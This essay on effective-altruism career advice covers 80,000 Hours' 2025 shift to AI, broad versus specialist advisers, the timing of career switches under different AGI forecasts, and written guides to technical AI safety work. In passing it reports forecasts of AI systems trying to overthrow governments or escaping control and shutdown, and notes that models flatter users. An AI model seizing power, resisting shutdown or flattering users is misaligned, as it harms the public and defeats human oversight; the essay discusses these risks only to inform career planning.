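Bowerman replied that the organisation's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. Chana Messinger had recently joined the staff from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that supports the wider movement. She accepted that fewer people would get involved in effective altruism but thought the loss worthwhile. Koehler hoped to reach new audiences, such as older people who respond to a sense of urgency. Jess Binksmith, another staff member, suggested that student groups offer a choice of advisers.

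These replies answer people who think 80,000 Hours owes the movement new members, but they don't answer Romain Barbe's objection that a narrower brand might be bad for AI safety too. He had discovered effective altruism while searching for ways to do good in his career, and was quite sure he would have skipped a website about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, gave the largest part of his donations to AI, and managed the French translation of the career guide. This is one person's recollection, and nobody knows how common such stories are, but it shows how a broad adviser can bring people to AI safety whom a specialist would miss. Koehler answered that 80,000 Hours planned to keep its general careers branding and test different wordings on users, which should preserve part of this route into AI safety.

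Other critics were more concerned about the causes that would lose attention. Zach Groff worked on AI full-time and largely accepted longtermism, but thought it was too uncertain which cause mattered most for a central organisation to commit to one. He thought that ranking existential risk above animal welfare or global health requires longtermism and perhaps *fanaticism*, which here means basing decisions on tiny chances of enormous outcomes. He also said that many members of the movement did not put existential risk first, and that some would never have joined a movement that ignored their cause. Koehler thought the risks from AGI were high enough to justify the priority without fanaticism, though it might still require some concern for future people. Their disagreement goes back to the scale score in 80,000 Hours' ranking, which depends heavily on how much future people count.

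Other causes had the most to lose on the podcast. One listener credited an episode on insect welfare with raising interest in that subject, and argued that most people who act on such episodes wouldn't have worked on AI instead. If so, a new AI episode doesn't replace what the insect episode would have achieved. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts, accepted that focusing on AI had major downsides. But only about 12 of the 38 episodes on the main feed in 2024 had focused on AI, which she thought didn't match the urgency the team felt. Cody Fenwick, also on the staff, said that work on nuclear weapons and pandemics remained in scope where it would matter in a world with rapidly advancing AI.

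Geoffrey Miller, who saw no credible way for AGI to go well, accused 80,000 Hours of having done harm by encouraging young people to join AI companies. He wanted it to campaign for a halt to AI development. Koehler thought work on a pause fit within the new strategy. She was less pessimistic than Miller about AGI, but more pessimistic about persuading the whole world to stop building a technology with so much commercial promise.

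The change was also criticised for coming without warning. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a forum user called BiologyTranslated, who was about to start university, knew of no public consultation beforehand. 80,000 Hours' coaching had helped BiologyTranslated turn from clinical medicine to preventing pandemics. BiologyTranslated argued that notice would have let other advisers prepare to fill the gap, and let student groups find out which pages in their courses would survive. One reply held that the announcement only made official what had long been true, and that blunt honesty helped young people more than an appearance of openness. Another commenter doubted that a warning would have done much beyond reducing the shock, and thought a consultation would have taken a lot of time.

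BiologyTranslated was partly persuaded by the point about honesty. The argument about time is less convincing. Messinger said 80,000 Hours had been discussing the change for more than a year, so giving a month's notice would have caused it little trouble. It published the detailed plans for each programme only in April, after people had asked both 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism about them. Groups that relied on its services could have used those plans before the announcement, even though 80,000 Hours didn't need the movement's permission.

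Rockwell and several others proposed keeping 80,000 Hours broad and starting an AI service under a new name, which might have protected the older brand if AI progress stalled. Staff had considered a second website, but Koehler leaned towards changing the existing one. The organisation wanted to tell its current readers what it believed, and creating a new organisation would take a lot of work at a time it considered urgent. Fenwick added that 80,000 Hours had been moving in this direction for years, so it had no separate non-AI section to split off.

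Forum user Jakob Lohmar argued that the movement needs at least one adviser open to every cause, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate because of its experience and reputation. Another user, Jason, pointed out that by the same reasoning the movement also needs a strong AI adviser, and 80,000 Hours was the best candidate for that job too. The question then is which gap somebody else could fill sooner. Jason's version of the problem is more useful than the debate over names, and the answer depends on how quickly a broad rival such as Probably Good can grow.

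The most specific request came from the user untanglerfish, who asked 80,000 Hours to promise publicly to return to broad work if AGI is delayed. The promise might take effect if yearly investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated test by 2030. Another user asked whether the organisation would publish its own warning signs. By mid-April 2025 no staff member had answered either user in the thread, and the May 2026 strategy contains no such commitment.

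A fixed trigger has drawbacks. A system may pass a test of AGI without being AGI, as Mathers' criticism of the Metaculus question illustrates, and investment may fall for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Still, in early 2026, when the organisation moved its most likely date for AGI beyond 2030, a published condition would have let readers see whether a delay of that size was supposed to matter.

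### Broad and specialist advisers

The Centre for Effective Altruism did not want to take over the broad role. Its chief executive, Zach Robinson, said it lacked the staff for career advising and named Probably Good as a natural home for much of the work. Probably Good relaunched its one-to-one advising on 18 April 2025, four weeks after 80,000 Hours announced its decision. The relaunch may have been a response, but Probably Good had won its grant to expand in late 2024, before the announcement.

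Probably Good argues that staying broad lets it help more kinds of people. It advises people who care about having an impact and want an overview of many causes, including ones that other organisations neglect, and it may then refer them to a specialist. It also aims to list a wider range of jobs. Someone who finds the argument for AI convincing but doesn't want to work on it can still get help there.

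By May 2026, Probably Good reported that it had held over 500 advising calls and helped more than 190 people change their career plans. It also reported helping more than 85 people move into careers it considered impactful, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period. To judge how much of this would have happened anyway, it asks people how likely they were to make the change without its help, then checks their answers against their written comments and the services they used. It calls the method a work in progress. The figures suggest that a broad adviser can grow quickly, but they don't show whether its clients do more good than those of a specialist.

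In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) took a position in between. He wanted the movement to take on the transition to a post-AGI society, including neglected subjects such as the welfare, character and persuasive powers of AI systems, rather than fade away or return to classic causes such as global health and animal welfare. An adviser that followed him could serve a philosopher or a psychologist better than one that stuck to traditional AI safety, though it would still have little to offer someone who wants to work on malaria.

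Imagine a 30-year-old hospital pharmacist who can't choose between global health and reducing the risk that AI helps someone create a pandemic. Each adviser would help her differently. At Probably Good she can compare the two and look at jobs in both, but its advisers cover many fields, so they are less likely to know which small AI biosecurity team is about to hire. 80,000 Hours can introduce her to experts and perhaps suggest her to an employer, but it already favours AI, and she is less likely to get a call if she leans towards global health. AI Safety Quest can explain the field in a short conversation and point her to courses. Successif would suit her best once she has decided on AI, since it supports experienced professionals throughout a career change.

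| Her position | Probably Good | 80,000 Hours | Advisers that serve only AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided between causes | Advice and jobs across many causes | A guide to comparing causes, from an adviser that puts AI first | An introduction to one of her options |
| Settled on AI safety | General advice, perhaps a referral | Calls, introductions, jobs and possibly headhunting | Courses, contacts and sometimes long-term support |
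| Not interested in AI | Advice and job listings | Older articles, fewer jobs, a higher bar for calls | Little |

Jason described career advice as a range from counselling, which starts from what the client wants, to recruitment, which starts from what the adviser wants done. 80,000 Hours was never pure counselling, since it would not have helped a client who wanted to become a better opera singer, and the 2025 decision moved it further towards recruitment. Neel Nanda, another forum user, saw an advantage in this, because people can make better decisions when they know that an adviser has strong views about where its advice leads. It makes sense for the pharmacist to see the broad adviser first and a specialist after she has narrowed her choice. Someone who has already chosen AI safety gains little from seeing the broad adviser.

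### A worked example with invented numbers

Whether an adviser does more good by specialising in AI depends on how many people it loses as a result, how many more of the rest move into AI safety, and how much more valuable those moves are.

Suppose a broad adviser reaches 100,000 people a year, and its advice leads 100 of them to move into AI safety and 100 into other causes. If it then specialises in AI safety, its audience falls to 70,000, but the share who move into AI safety doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, so 140 people do. Nobody moves into other causes any more. Each move into another cause counts as one unit of value.

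| Value of one move into AI safety | Total for the broad adviser | Total for the specialist | Audience at which the specialist breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 140 | 100,000 |
| 2.5 | 350 | 350 | 70,000 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 1,400 | 55,000 |
| 3,000 | 300,100 | 420,000 | about 50,000 |

The specialist adviser produces 40 more moves into AI safety and 100 fewer into other causes, so it does better only if an AI move is worth more than 2.5 of the others. People who think AI and global health are about equally important should therefore prefer the broad adviser. 80,000 Hours thinks AI is far more important, and its method can produce a ratio in the thousands, as in the earlier comparison with global health. For anyone with that view, the other causes hardly affect the total, so the choice depends only on whether specialising produces more AI safety workers than staying broad did.

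In the example it does, but only because the share who move doubles. If the share rose to 1.5 in 1,000, the specialist would produce 105 AI safety workers instead of 140, and would come out ahead only if an AI move were worth more than 20 of the others. At 1.4 in 1,000 it would produce 98, fewer than the broad adviser, and would do worse however important AI is. The result therefore depends mainly on whether the share who move into AI safety rises by more than enough to make up for the smaller audience.

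Other advisers may pick up some of the people whom the specialist turns away. If they helped half of the 100 people whom other causes would otherwise lose, specialising would be better once an AI move was worth more than 1.25 moves to other causes. But some people who start with another cause move to AI later, as Barbe partly did with his donations. If 20 of the broad adviser's 100 did so, the break-even value would rise from 2.5 to 4. In March 2025 the staff of 80,000 Hours expected that their audience might shrink, but they did not estimate in the announcement or their replies by how much, or how many more of the remaining readers would have to move into AI safety to make up for it.

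## How soon to switch: building skills first or moving now

Someone who has decided to work on AI safety can apply now for the most useful job within reach, or first spend a year or more building career capital through a degree or a demanding job elsewhere. Waiting makes sense if the extra skill makes up for the lost time, which depends partly on how soon AGI arrives. A two-year degree would take up a small part of the time she has to help if AGI is 15 years away, but all of it if AGI is two years away.

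How soon to switch also depends on experience. A new graduate may become several times more useful after two years of training, while a senior civil servant already has much of the knowledge and many of the contacts that training would provide. Skills can also lose value while a person is still learning them, if AI learns to do the same work more cheaply.

### Career capital in the 2017 and 2023 guides

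In the 2017 version of its career guide, 80,000 Hours told readers to concentrate on *transferable career capital*, the kind they could use in almost any field, and suggested consulting as one way to build it. This advice suits someone who doesn't yet know which problem she will work on better than someone who does. By the end of that year, the organisation was already steering readers who shared its priorities towards its priority paths.

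Trying to go straight into such work turned out badly for some people. *The career and the community* (2019), a post on the blog Thinking Complete, blamed the claim that effective altruism was "talent-constrained". Talented graduates acted on it before building any skills on the job, couldn't find work in the movement's organisations and became disillusioned. This is one observer's account, but 80,000 Hours had already published a post to correct the same misunderstanding.

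80,000 Hours substantially changed its advice on career capital in its 2023 guide. It had come to think that its emphasis on transferable career capital could mislead people, so it now told them to get good at something useful. A graduate who wants to work on AI policy would probably do better in a junior post at a government technology office than at a consulting firm. The new advice helps her choose what to learn but not decide when she has learned enough.

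80,000 Hours says it restarted its headhunting in 2023 partly because transformative AI seemed more likely to come soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive.

### Seniority against urgency in Todd's 2026 book

Benjamin Todd's *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* came out on 26 May 2026. 80,000 Hours describes it as a complete revision of the career guide, with a large new section on AI that covers the risks, ways to reduce them, and how automation should affect a reader's plans and choice of skills.

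In a podcast interview recorded that month, Todd set out three scenarios for when AI might outperform people at most tasks, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He doesn't think everyone should plan for the shortest scenario. A senior government official already has influence and would lose the most by waiting. A new graduate has very little influence, so she could contribute most in the longer scenarios, where she would have time to train first.

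By the same reasoning, some career capital loses its value over time. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff at leading AI companies that they have rare influence which "may disappear soon". An engineer can press her employer for stronger safeguards while it depends on her work, but she will have much less bargaining power once AI can replace her.

Todd is less pessimistic about skills in general, because automating part of a job often increases demand for the people who do it. He gives the example of radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analysing images. AI has become good at this, yet radiologists' employment has risen and their average pay in the United States is around $500,000 a year. Cash machines halved the staff each bank branch needed, but banks opened so many more branches that the number of clerks rose for 20 years, until online banking replaced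 them.

He therefore advises people to start from the skills that are valuable now and adjust for automation. He expects management, social skills, messy practical judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to hold their value better than routine work. He thinks a student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because the pay gap is large and may take a long time to close. The Hindustan Times quotes his advice to "ride the wave" by moving to whatever skills are most valuable at the time. On this view, a long course in one narrow technique is riskier than it used to be, especially if the student can't use the technique until she finishes the course.

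Many experienced people may not need further training. Todd says organisations working on AI risk want managers, accountants, recruiters and communications staff, and that people without a background in AI can move into some of these roles within a couple of months. Employers don't always agree. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who was changing fields after more than 20 years in public health, heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid to fit in.

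### The appeal of November 2026

80,000 Hours argued for switching much more urgently on 30 November 2026, when it published *It's still up to us in 2027*, subtitled "Spend 2027 working on AI safety" (80,000 Hours, *Archive*, 2026). The author, Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host who had earlier acknowledged major downsides to the focus on AI, addressed people who think *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, may be only a year or two away, and who had been building career capital or putting off a change. When such people had previously asked her whether to switch, she had answered "Yeah, maybe". She now asked anyone who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

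She extended the request to people working on other causes, though she found this painful because some of them were saving children's lives or sparing animals from torture. She argued that AI safety needed people who had spent years thinking carefully about which problems matter, and that they could go back to their old work afterwards.

Her main reason was that AI companies seemed close to handing over AI development to their own models, which could make progress much faster as early as 2027. That might lead within 12 to 18 months to a point of no return, when companies would have systems that were smarter than people in every way and that nobody could control or switch off. She also saw an opening because most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, California had passed a law making the largest developers report how they manage serious risks, and members of Congress had proposed ways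 to slow the technology. Rodriguez added that safety organisations couldn't find enough of the right people, a claim that needs checking against the number of applicants they turn away.

For the choice of work she relied on Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, who thinks most people should do one of the following:

- influence AI companies, as employees or as outside advocates;
- influence policy that can change quickly, such as state law;
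- do safety research that can pay off soon.

Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving is among 80,000 Hours' largest funders and also funds some of the groups she named as places to work. According to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, Zabel runs a team that looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI came soon. Her list is a good guide for someone who already expects that, but it isn't evidence about whether to expect it.

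Rodriguez warned that employers want people who understand the field and can direct their own work, and that applicants may hear nothing back. 80,000 Hours' advisers had told her that people reasonably often drop out once they see how much effort a switch takes. She recommended online courses, writing and side projects as evidence of ability, citing a colleague whom 80,000 Hours hired after he built his own site for matching people with AI safety jobs. She still wanted people to try, because those who failed would at least know they had done their best.

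That is little consolation to someone who gives up a good job first. But Rodriguez asked people to plan and apply, which they can do in the evenings while employed. They give up more if they resign or abandon a degree.

### What a month's delay costs

Rodriguez supported her case for urgency with a calculation from Zabel. If someone has one year left to make a difference and needs three months to learn the field, find a job and settle in, they have nine useful months. Waiting a month leaves eight, a loss of about 11%.

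The loss is much smaller if more time remains. The table below repeats the calculation for longer periods. Its last column uses the same method to show how much more useful a year of full-time training before the switch would have to make the person to break even.

| Time left | Useful months if she switches now | Share lost by waiting one month | Gain needed from a year of training |
|---|---|---|---|
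| 1 year | 9 | 11% | No gain is enough |
| 3 years | 33 | 3% | 57% |
| 5 years | 57 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 15 years | 177 | 0.6% | 7% |

With three years left, a year of training would cut her useful months from 33 to 21, so she would have to do 57% more good in each remaining month to make up for it. A new graduate might manage that, but few people with ten years of relevant experience would. With 15 years left, almost any decent course would be worth taking. Even a five-year doctorate would be worthwhile if it made her about 50% more useful, but with only five years left, she would finish it too late.

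Nobody knows which row applies. If she thinks all four are equally likely, she would have 69 useful months on average, and a year of training would have to make her about 20% more useful. Most of those months come from the 15-year case. Rodriguez would object that a month in 2027 could matter far more than a month in 2040. If each month in the one-year case counted ten times as much as any other, the training would have to make her about 55% more useful.

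People disagree about whether short timelines deserve that extra weight. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that it depends on the type of work. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if AGI comes soon. Helping candidates win junior political offices is worth more if AGI comes in 2035 or 2045, because they will have had time to rise. Building up AI safety work in China also takes years. Someone talented at such slow work gives up more by hurrying than the table suggests.

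The leader of the campaign group PauseAI US argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most new forecasts shouldn't change anyone's plans, because a strong plan works under many timelines. That may be true for a campaigner who wants to halt AI development regardless of the timeline, but it can't be true for a student deciding whether to begin a doctorate.

The three-month estimate also matters. If the switch takes nine months, only three useful months remain in the one-year case, and a one-month delay would lose a third of them rather than a ninth. But the switch would be much less worthwhile, since she would be changing her life for three months of work. Her chance of finding a job similarly reduces the benefit. If that chance is one in three, the nine months Rodriguez promises become three on average.

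How much time people lose by waiting also depends on application deadlines. Many enter the field through fellowships and training programmes that take applications for a short period once or twice a year. Applications for many of the winter programmes had already closed by October 2026, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Missing a deadline by a day could delay someone by six months, though waiting until January might make no difference if they are between deadlines.

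### If the forecast is wrong

Rodriguez wrote just after several prominent forecasters had brought their dates forward. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development down. He relied heavily on a November report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, on the automation of research at Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, expected much faster progress within a year or two. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he thought AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

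Others drew more cautious conclusions from the same report. In *AI #194*, the newsletter writer thezvi saw a real chance of passing the point of no return in 2027, but thought people had changed their forecasts too much and told readers to be ready for life to still look mostly normal in 2029. The note added to 80,000 Hours' website in early 2026 still gave 2030 to 2035 as more likely for AGI than any earlier period.

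A forecaster can also think that 2027 is the most likely single year but that a later date is more likely overall. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI 2027*, and months after publication they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Someone who reads "most likely in 2027" as "probably by 2027" will be too quick to give up a long-term plan.

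If the short forecasts are right, a person who stays in training will miss the period that matters. If they are wrong, how much she loses by switching depends on what she left. A pharmacist who spends 2027 at an AI biosecurity group can probably return to a hospital. A doctoral student who drops out in her third year may find it hard to go back, and could reach 2032 less qualified for the research jobs she wanted. Someone who spends the year on unsuccessful applications loses time, money and perhaps confidence. Rodriguez remembers job applications as some of the lowest points of her twenties.

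The work left behind suffers too. People can return to their old causes, as Rodriguez promises, but a vaccine programme that loses its manager in January may be in poor shape when she comes back, and her return won't help the children it would have reached in the meantime. The damage is smaller if a colleague can take over or if the person who leaves gives money instead. Todd calculates that giving 10% of a typical US graduate's salary of $77,000 to a malaria charity saves about 20 times as many lives as working full-time as a doctor. The loss is therefore worst where a cause lacks skilled people and donations can't easily replace them.

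Some people can help without leaving their jobs. Todd suggests that people who want to stay in global health think about how to use AI there. Five days before Rodriguez's appeal, Wiblin (2026) accepted in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that most people can't work on AI safety full-time, and encouraged them to make AI a higher political priority instead.

Switching quickly also does little good if the new job produces results slowly. Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people already in AI safety are pursuing plans that won't produce results within 6 to 12 months. He would have them press AI companies or the California state government for a slowdown, or lobby in Washington if a serious enough incident occurs. By his reasoning, someone who rushes from global health into a two-year policy research project gains nothing from the rush, even if Jurkovic's forecast is right.

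An experienced person who finds forecasts of AGI within a few years plausible can reasonably apply for jobs now, keep her present job until she has an offer, and ask her employer whether she could return. A student near the end of a degree should usually finish it, and can use the remaining months to build the portfolio that employers want. Someone at the start of a long doctorate has the hardest choice, because the degree is worthwhile only if AGI is many years away. Before she commits five years, she should ask an adviser for a range of dates and the reasons for them.

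## Written guides to entering technical AI safety work

People retraining for technical AI safety, the research and engineering side of the field, have to work out what to learn, in what order, and how to tell whether they are any good at it. Many consult a written guide before they speak to an adviser. The main guides agree on most early steps, such as learning the programming language Python and understanding how language models work. They differ on doctorates, on when to stop reading and start experimenting, and on what to learn now that AI can write code.

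### What a guide can and cannot do

Anyone can use a guide, including people an adviser has turned down, and readers can go back to it for months. A guide also has room for detail. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, gw (2024) explained that most conversations with junior people at conferences covered the same few questions, whose answers wouldn't fit into half an hour. Other researchers can also correct a guide in public, whereas bad advice on a private call may go unnoticed.

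*Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) lists the 67 courses, articles, fellowships and organisations that 80,000 Hours' advisers most often recommend. The page groups them by type but doesn't put them in order, so a chemist and a software engineer get the same list and have to work out where to start.

Too much advice can also slow people down. A recent graduate who commented on one guide described following links from article to article, each with a new argument for doing something else, and learning much less as a result. An adviser can pick one option and tell the person to start. Advisers can also comment on people's work and introduce them to others in the field, and may know who is currently hiring.

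Technical guides leave out most nontechnical work in the field. 80,000 Hours tried to correct this in a newsletter by a staff member who had been a writer and editor, mostly on religion and medieval history. She suggested that people in marketing, operations or government look for the AI safety version of the job they already have. This is a good starting point for someone who dislikes maths and programming.

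### The current guides

The most thorough guide is 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research*, which is for people with a quantitative background. It advises readers to learn Python, then some linear algebra, calculus and probability, then basic machine learning, and then AI safety itself, before choosing between a doctorate and a job. The review distinguishes empirical research (experiments on existing AI systems) from theoretical research (mathematical reasoning about future ones). It also distinguishes research leads, who choose and direct projects, from contributors, who carry them out.

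Its most useful part is a set of tests from employers. Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that it would probably want to interview an engineer who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview someone who could add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, in a few weeks. These tests are more informative than a course certificate because they come from people who decide whom to interview.

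Three researchers checked the review, which 80,000 Hours describes as a medium-depth investigation. One of them, Jacob Hilton, wrote a curriculum that the review recommends. The writer discloses in a footnote that Hilton is their brother.

Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, is more specific about time. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's team for *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what happens inside an AI model. He wrote for people who know basic Python and introductory machine learning, and divided the work into three stages:

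- up to a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics;
- two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each;
- research sprints of one or two weeks, dropping each project at the end unless it is going very well.

Nanda bases his advice on his own experience and that of people he has mentored through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with researchers for several months. He says that those entirely new to the subject often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. But they passed a competitive selection process and met him every week, so someone who follows his guide alone shouldn't expect the same.

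Two other guides are by people newer to the field. A facilitator for the training organisation BlueDot Impact wrote *How to be an AI safety research engineer* as the advice they wished they had received. A data scientist wrote *An Outsider's Roadmap into AI Safety Research (2025)* one month after deciding to change careers.

| Guide | Date | Intended reader | Time needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
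| 80,000 Hours, career review | Probably 2023, with later additions | People with a quantitative background | Under a year for exceptional people, possibly several years for others | Employers' tests, expert reviewers |
| 80,000 Hours, list of 67 resources | June 2025 | Anyone interested in technical work | Not stated | Advisers' usual recommendations |
| Nanda | September 2025 | People who know some Python and machine learning | One month, then two to four weeks, then repeated sprints | His own career and the people he mentors |
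| *How to be an AI safety research engineer* | Undated, but recent | Aspiring engineers | About a year, including the job hunt | The writer's own career |
| *An Outsider’s Roadmap* | 2025 | Professionals from other fields | For the maths alone, a few weeks with a science background and six months or more without | Other guides, job adverts and one month's experience |

Nearly all these writers recommend the same two courses. BlueDot's alignment course usually comes first and introduces the research through readings and group discussions. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches the practical side through coding exercises. People can work through either alone, but the data scientist advises joining a BlueDot group for the company and contacts. 80,000 Hours also warns that many people find independent study hard because it offers little structure and mentorship.

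### Earlier guides and what replaced them

80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* goes back to an August 2016 syllabus and a June 2017 review of machine-learning doctorates. In November 2018 the organisation published a guide for machine-learning engineers with Catherine Olsson, then at the research group Google Brain. Olsson had started a doctorate on computational models of human vision, and 80,000 Hours used her as an example in its older *AI safety researcher career review*. That review presented engineering as a good alternative for people who didn't want to be research scientists. This widened the advice of 2017, when Wiblin mainly recommended a doctorate from a top university.

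Charlie Rogers-Smith published a step-by-step guide to technical careers in 2022. 80,000 Hours based much of its current review on that guide and also incorporated the 2018 advice to engineers. The older guides are still online, and 80,000 Hours still recommends Rogers-Smith's for its practical detail, including how to get funding for a career change.

For some time, newcomers had little help getting from the introductory course to useful work. In *ojorgensen's Shortform*, ojorgensen complained that the community didn't make this gap clear, and that the best training programmes had too few mentors to take everyone who could benefit. Gabriel Mukobi's *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering* helped by dividing the skills into levels, each with an objective readers could check themselves against. Nanda and Smith listed the prerequisites for interpretability because they thought people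 wildly overestimated them. Nanda then wrote *Concrete steps to get started in transformer mechanistic interpretability*, and his 2025 guide updates this advice.

No single guide has replaced Richard Ngo's general career advice from 2023. 80,000 Hours still lists it among its 67 resources, along with narrower guides such as Nanda's.

### Whether to do a doctorate

80,000 Hours considers a doctorate close to the default for people who want to lead research, because it gives them practice in setting their own agenda and the vast majority of research leads have one. It thinks most contributors don't need one. Nanda has no doctorate and believes that trying to get one would have made his career far less successful, though he admits his experience biases him. He thinks the main benefit of a doctorate is working under a better researcher. He therefore advises students to talk privately to a supervisor's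 current students, compare their other options at least every six months, and leave if something better comes up.

The BlueDot facilitator calls a degree "the second-class option" for anyone who can get a fellowship (a short training programme with a mentor). But the facilitator also says that credentials matter for the most competitive jobs, and that a student loan can cover living costs while someone works through ARENA.

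Both sides base their arguments on people who succeeded. Many of today's research leads probably trained before fellowships became a common way in, so the number with doctorates may exaggerate how much a newcomer needs one. Nanda's career is also a weak guide. He told 80,000 Hours that it was mostly luck, since he joined a tiny field just as it began to grow. Fellowships are also hard to get, and the facilitator says that MATS accepts a smaller share of applicants than Harvard. Anyone with the choice can apply for both doctorates and fellowships, then decide once they know who would supervise them.

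In August 2026 the 80,000 Hours review still told readers that this choice shouldn't depend much on timelines. It gave three reasons: personal fit matters more than a delay, doctoral students can do useful research, and they can drop out if AGI seems closer. Three months later, Rodriguez urged people to spend 2027 working on AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with that advice.

### Whether to read or experiment first

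Nanda tells newcomers to stop studying the basics after a month, even if they haven't finished, because academics in particular tend to spend months on papers before they write any code. When a reader asked whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area, Nanda replied that a weekend on a small project would teach them more about their fit than a lot of reading. He added that a project helps less with judging which research matters most.

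80,000 Hours recommends more study before the first project, but advises people to find out how much machine learning their intended role requires before they spend hundreds of hours studying the subject.

The right balance depends on the type of research. Interpretability experiments on small models run quickly and take little compute, and Nanda suggests aiming for a new chart every few minutes. Theoretical researchers can't test ideas that quickly. For them, 80,000 Hours suggests spending 10 to 100 hours reading about one topic, then a similar time trying to come up with new ideas about it.

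Newcomers who start early may choose a subject that experienced researchers have given up on. Nanda accepts this risk for throwaway projects, whose purpose is practice, but wants people to think harder about their choice of topic once projects last longer than a week.

### What to learn when AI can write code

As of August 2026, 80,000 Hours' learning steps did not mention AI coding tools. Nanda thinks it is a mistake not to use them as a core part of research coding. He found the people he mentored in early 2025 strikingly better than those he had mentored six months earlier, and attributes much of the difference to better AI models. He also recommends using AI as a tutor that explains papers, sets exercises and criticises the learner's summaries. Since models tend to flatter users, he suggests telling the model that someone else wrote the summary.

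Learners still need to understand programming. Nanda doesn't mind if they need a lot of AI help to code a technique, as long as they can explain how it works. But weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers, and he expects working in a large shared codebase to be harder to automate than writing short scripts. The BlueDot facilitator's more immediate reason to learn is that applicants to ARENA and MATS often have to pass coding interviews without AI, even though researchers now use it all the time. The facilitator recommends practising for these interviews only when applying somewhere that holds them.

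AI tools also weaken the employers' tests. If a coding agent writes most of a replication, finishing it in a few hundred hours no longer shows that someone can program at the level Google DeepMind had in mind. They can learn more about their ability by checking whether their results match the paper's and working out why any differ. Beginners should probably spend more time designing experiments and catching errors than the older guides suggest, and less memorising a library's details.

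### A 22-week study plan

Nanda's guide is the easiest to turn into a timetable because he limits the time for each stage. Suppose a web developer knows Python and some machine learning, wants to try interpretability, and can study 15 hours a week while keeping her job. The plan below follows his stages, though she could divide the hours differently.

| Weeks | Hours | Work | Test before moving on |
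|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | A small project on an open AI model, with AI help | Does she want to continue when something breaks? |
| 2–3 | 30 | Linear algebra, and PyTorch, the usual software for neural networks | Can she explain to a friend what a change of basis does? |
| 4–6 | 45 | ARENA's lesson on building a transformer, the design behind language models | Can she rebuild its attention mechanism and explain it without notes? |
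| 7–9 | 45 | ARENA's lessons on interpretability tools and activation patching | Can she find which part of a small model produces a given answer? |
| 10 | 15 | One paper read closely, and a steering exercise | Does steering change the model's output as expected? |
| 11–16 | 90 | Three throwaway projects of 30 hours each | Has she disproved at least one of her own ideas? |
| 17–20 | 60 | One research sprint | Can she give good reasons for continuing or stopping? |
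| 21–22 | 30 | A public write-up, which she sends to researchers | Can a stranger tell what she found? |

*Activation patching* means copying some of a model's internal activity from one input to another and seeing whether the output changes. In week 10's steering exercise, which comes from Nanda, she gets an AI model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, measures the average difference in the small model's internal activity between the two sets, and adds that difference while the small model writes. Another AI model then rates the text, which should become happier. The exercise is a good test because she knows what the result should be.

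She will find the later tests harder to judge by herself. Nanda recommends spending at least an hour after each project on what worked, what failed and what to do differently. 80,000 Hours points out that enjoyment can follow expertise, so failing an early test isn't a reason to give up at once. She could repeat the stage once with a different project, and look at other kinds of work if she still dislikes it.

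The plan takes 330 hours, or just over eight weeks at 40 hours a week. By the end she will have one small piece of public research. She won't have passed Google DeepMind's old test, since reproducing a single paper could take as long as the entire plan. The BlueDot facilitator allows about a year for learning and job hunting together, which leaves her about 30 weeks to find work. She should apply earlier to any programme whose deadline falls before week 22.

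### How a guide goes out of date

The 80,000 Hours review has been edited recently, but much of it is unchanged since the organisation cross-posted it as new under the title *AI safety technical research career review*. In August 2026 it still gave a 2020 figure for software engineers' pay and a 2022 estimate of about 300 people working in technical AI safety, with a range of 76 to 536. Its links to much newer podcast episodes make it look more current than it is.

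Writers also copy old facts from one another. The data scientist's 2025 guide repeats the 2022 estimate, though it gives the year. It also presents Google DeepMind's test as a sign of readiness for research, but the team had offered it only as a rough way to decide whom to interview for engineering jobs.

Advice on research topics can go out of date even faster. The data scientist introduces *sparse autoencoders* as a core concept in interpretability. These separate a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to name. In September 2025, Nanda thought the field was at the tail end of a fad for small improvements to this technique. He still considers it a useful tool, so it is worth learning, but improving it may be a poor choice for a beginner's first serious project.

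Organisations' names can help readers date a guide. *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* recommends the introductory course under its former host, EA Cambridge, while newer guides name BlueDot. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* is undated but mentions Coefficient Giving, so it must be more recent than that organisation's name change. This method only works for text that nobody has edited. The 80,000 Hours review, for example, uses the new name alongside pay figures from 2020.

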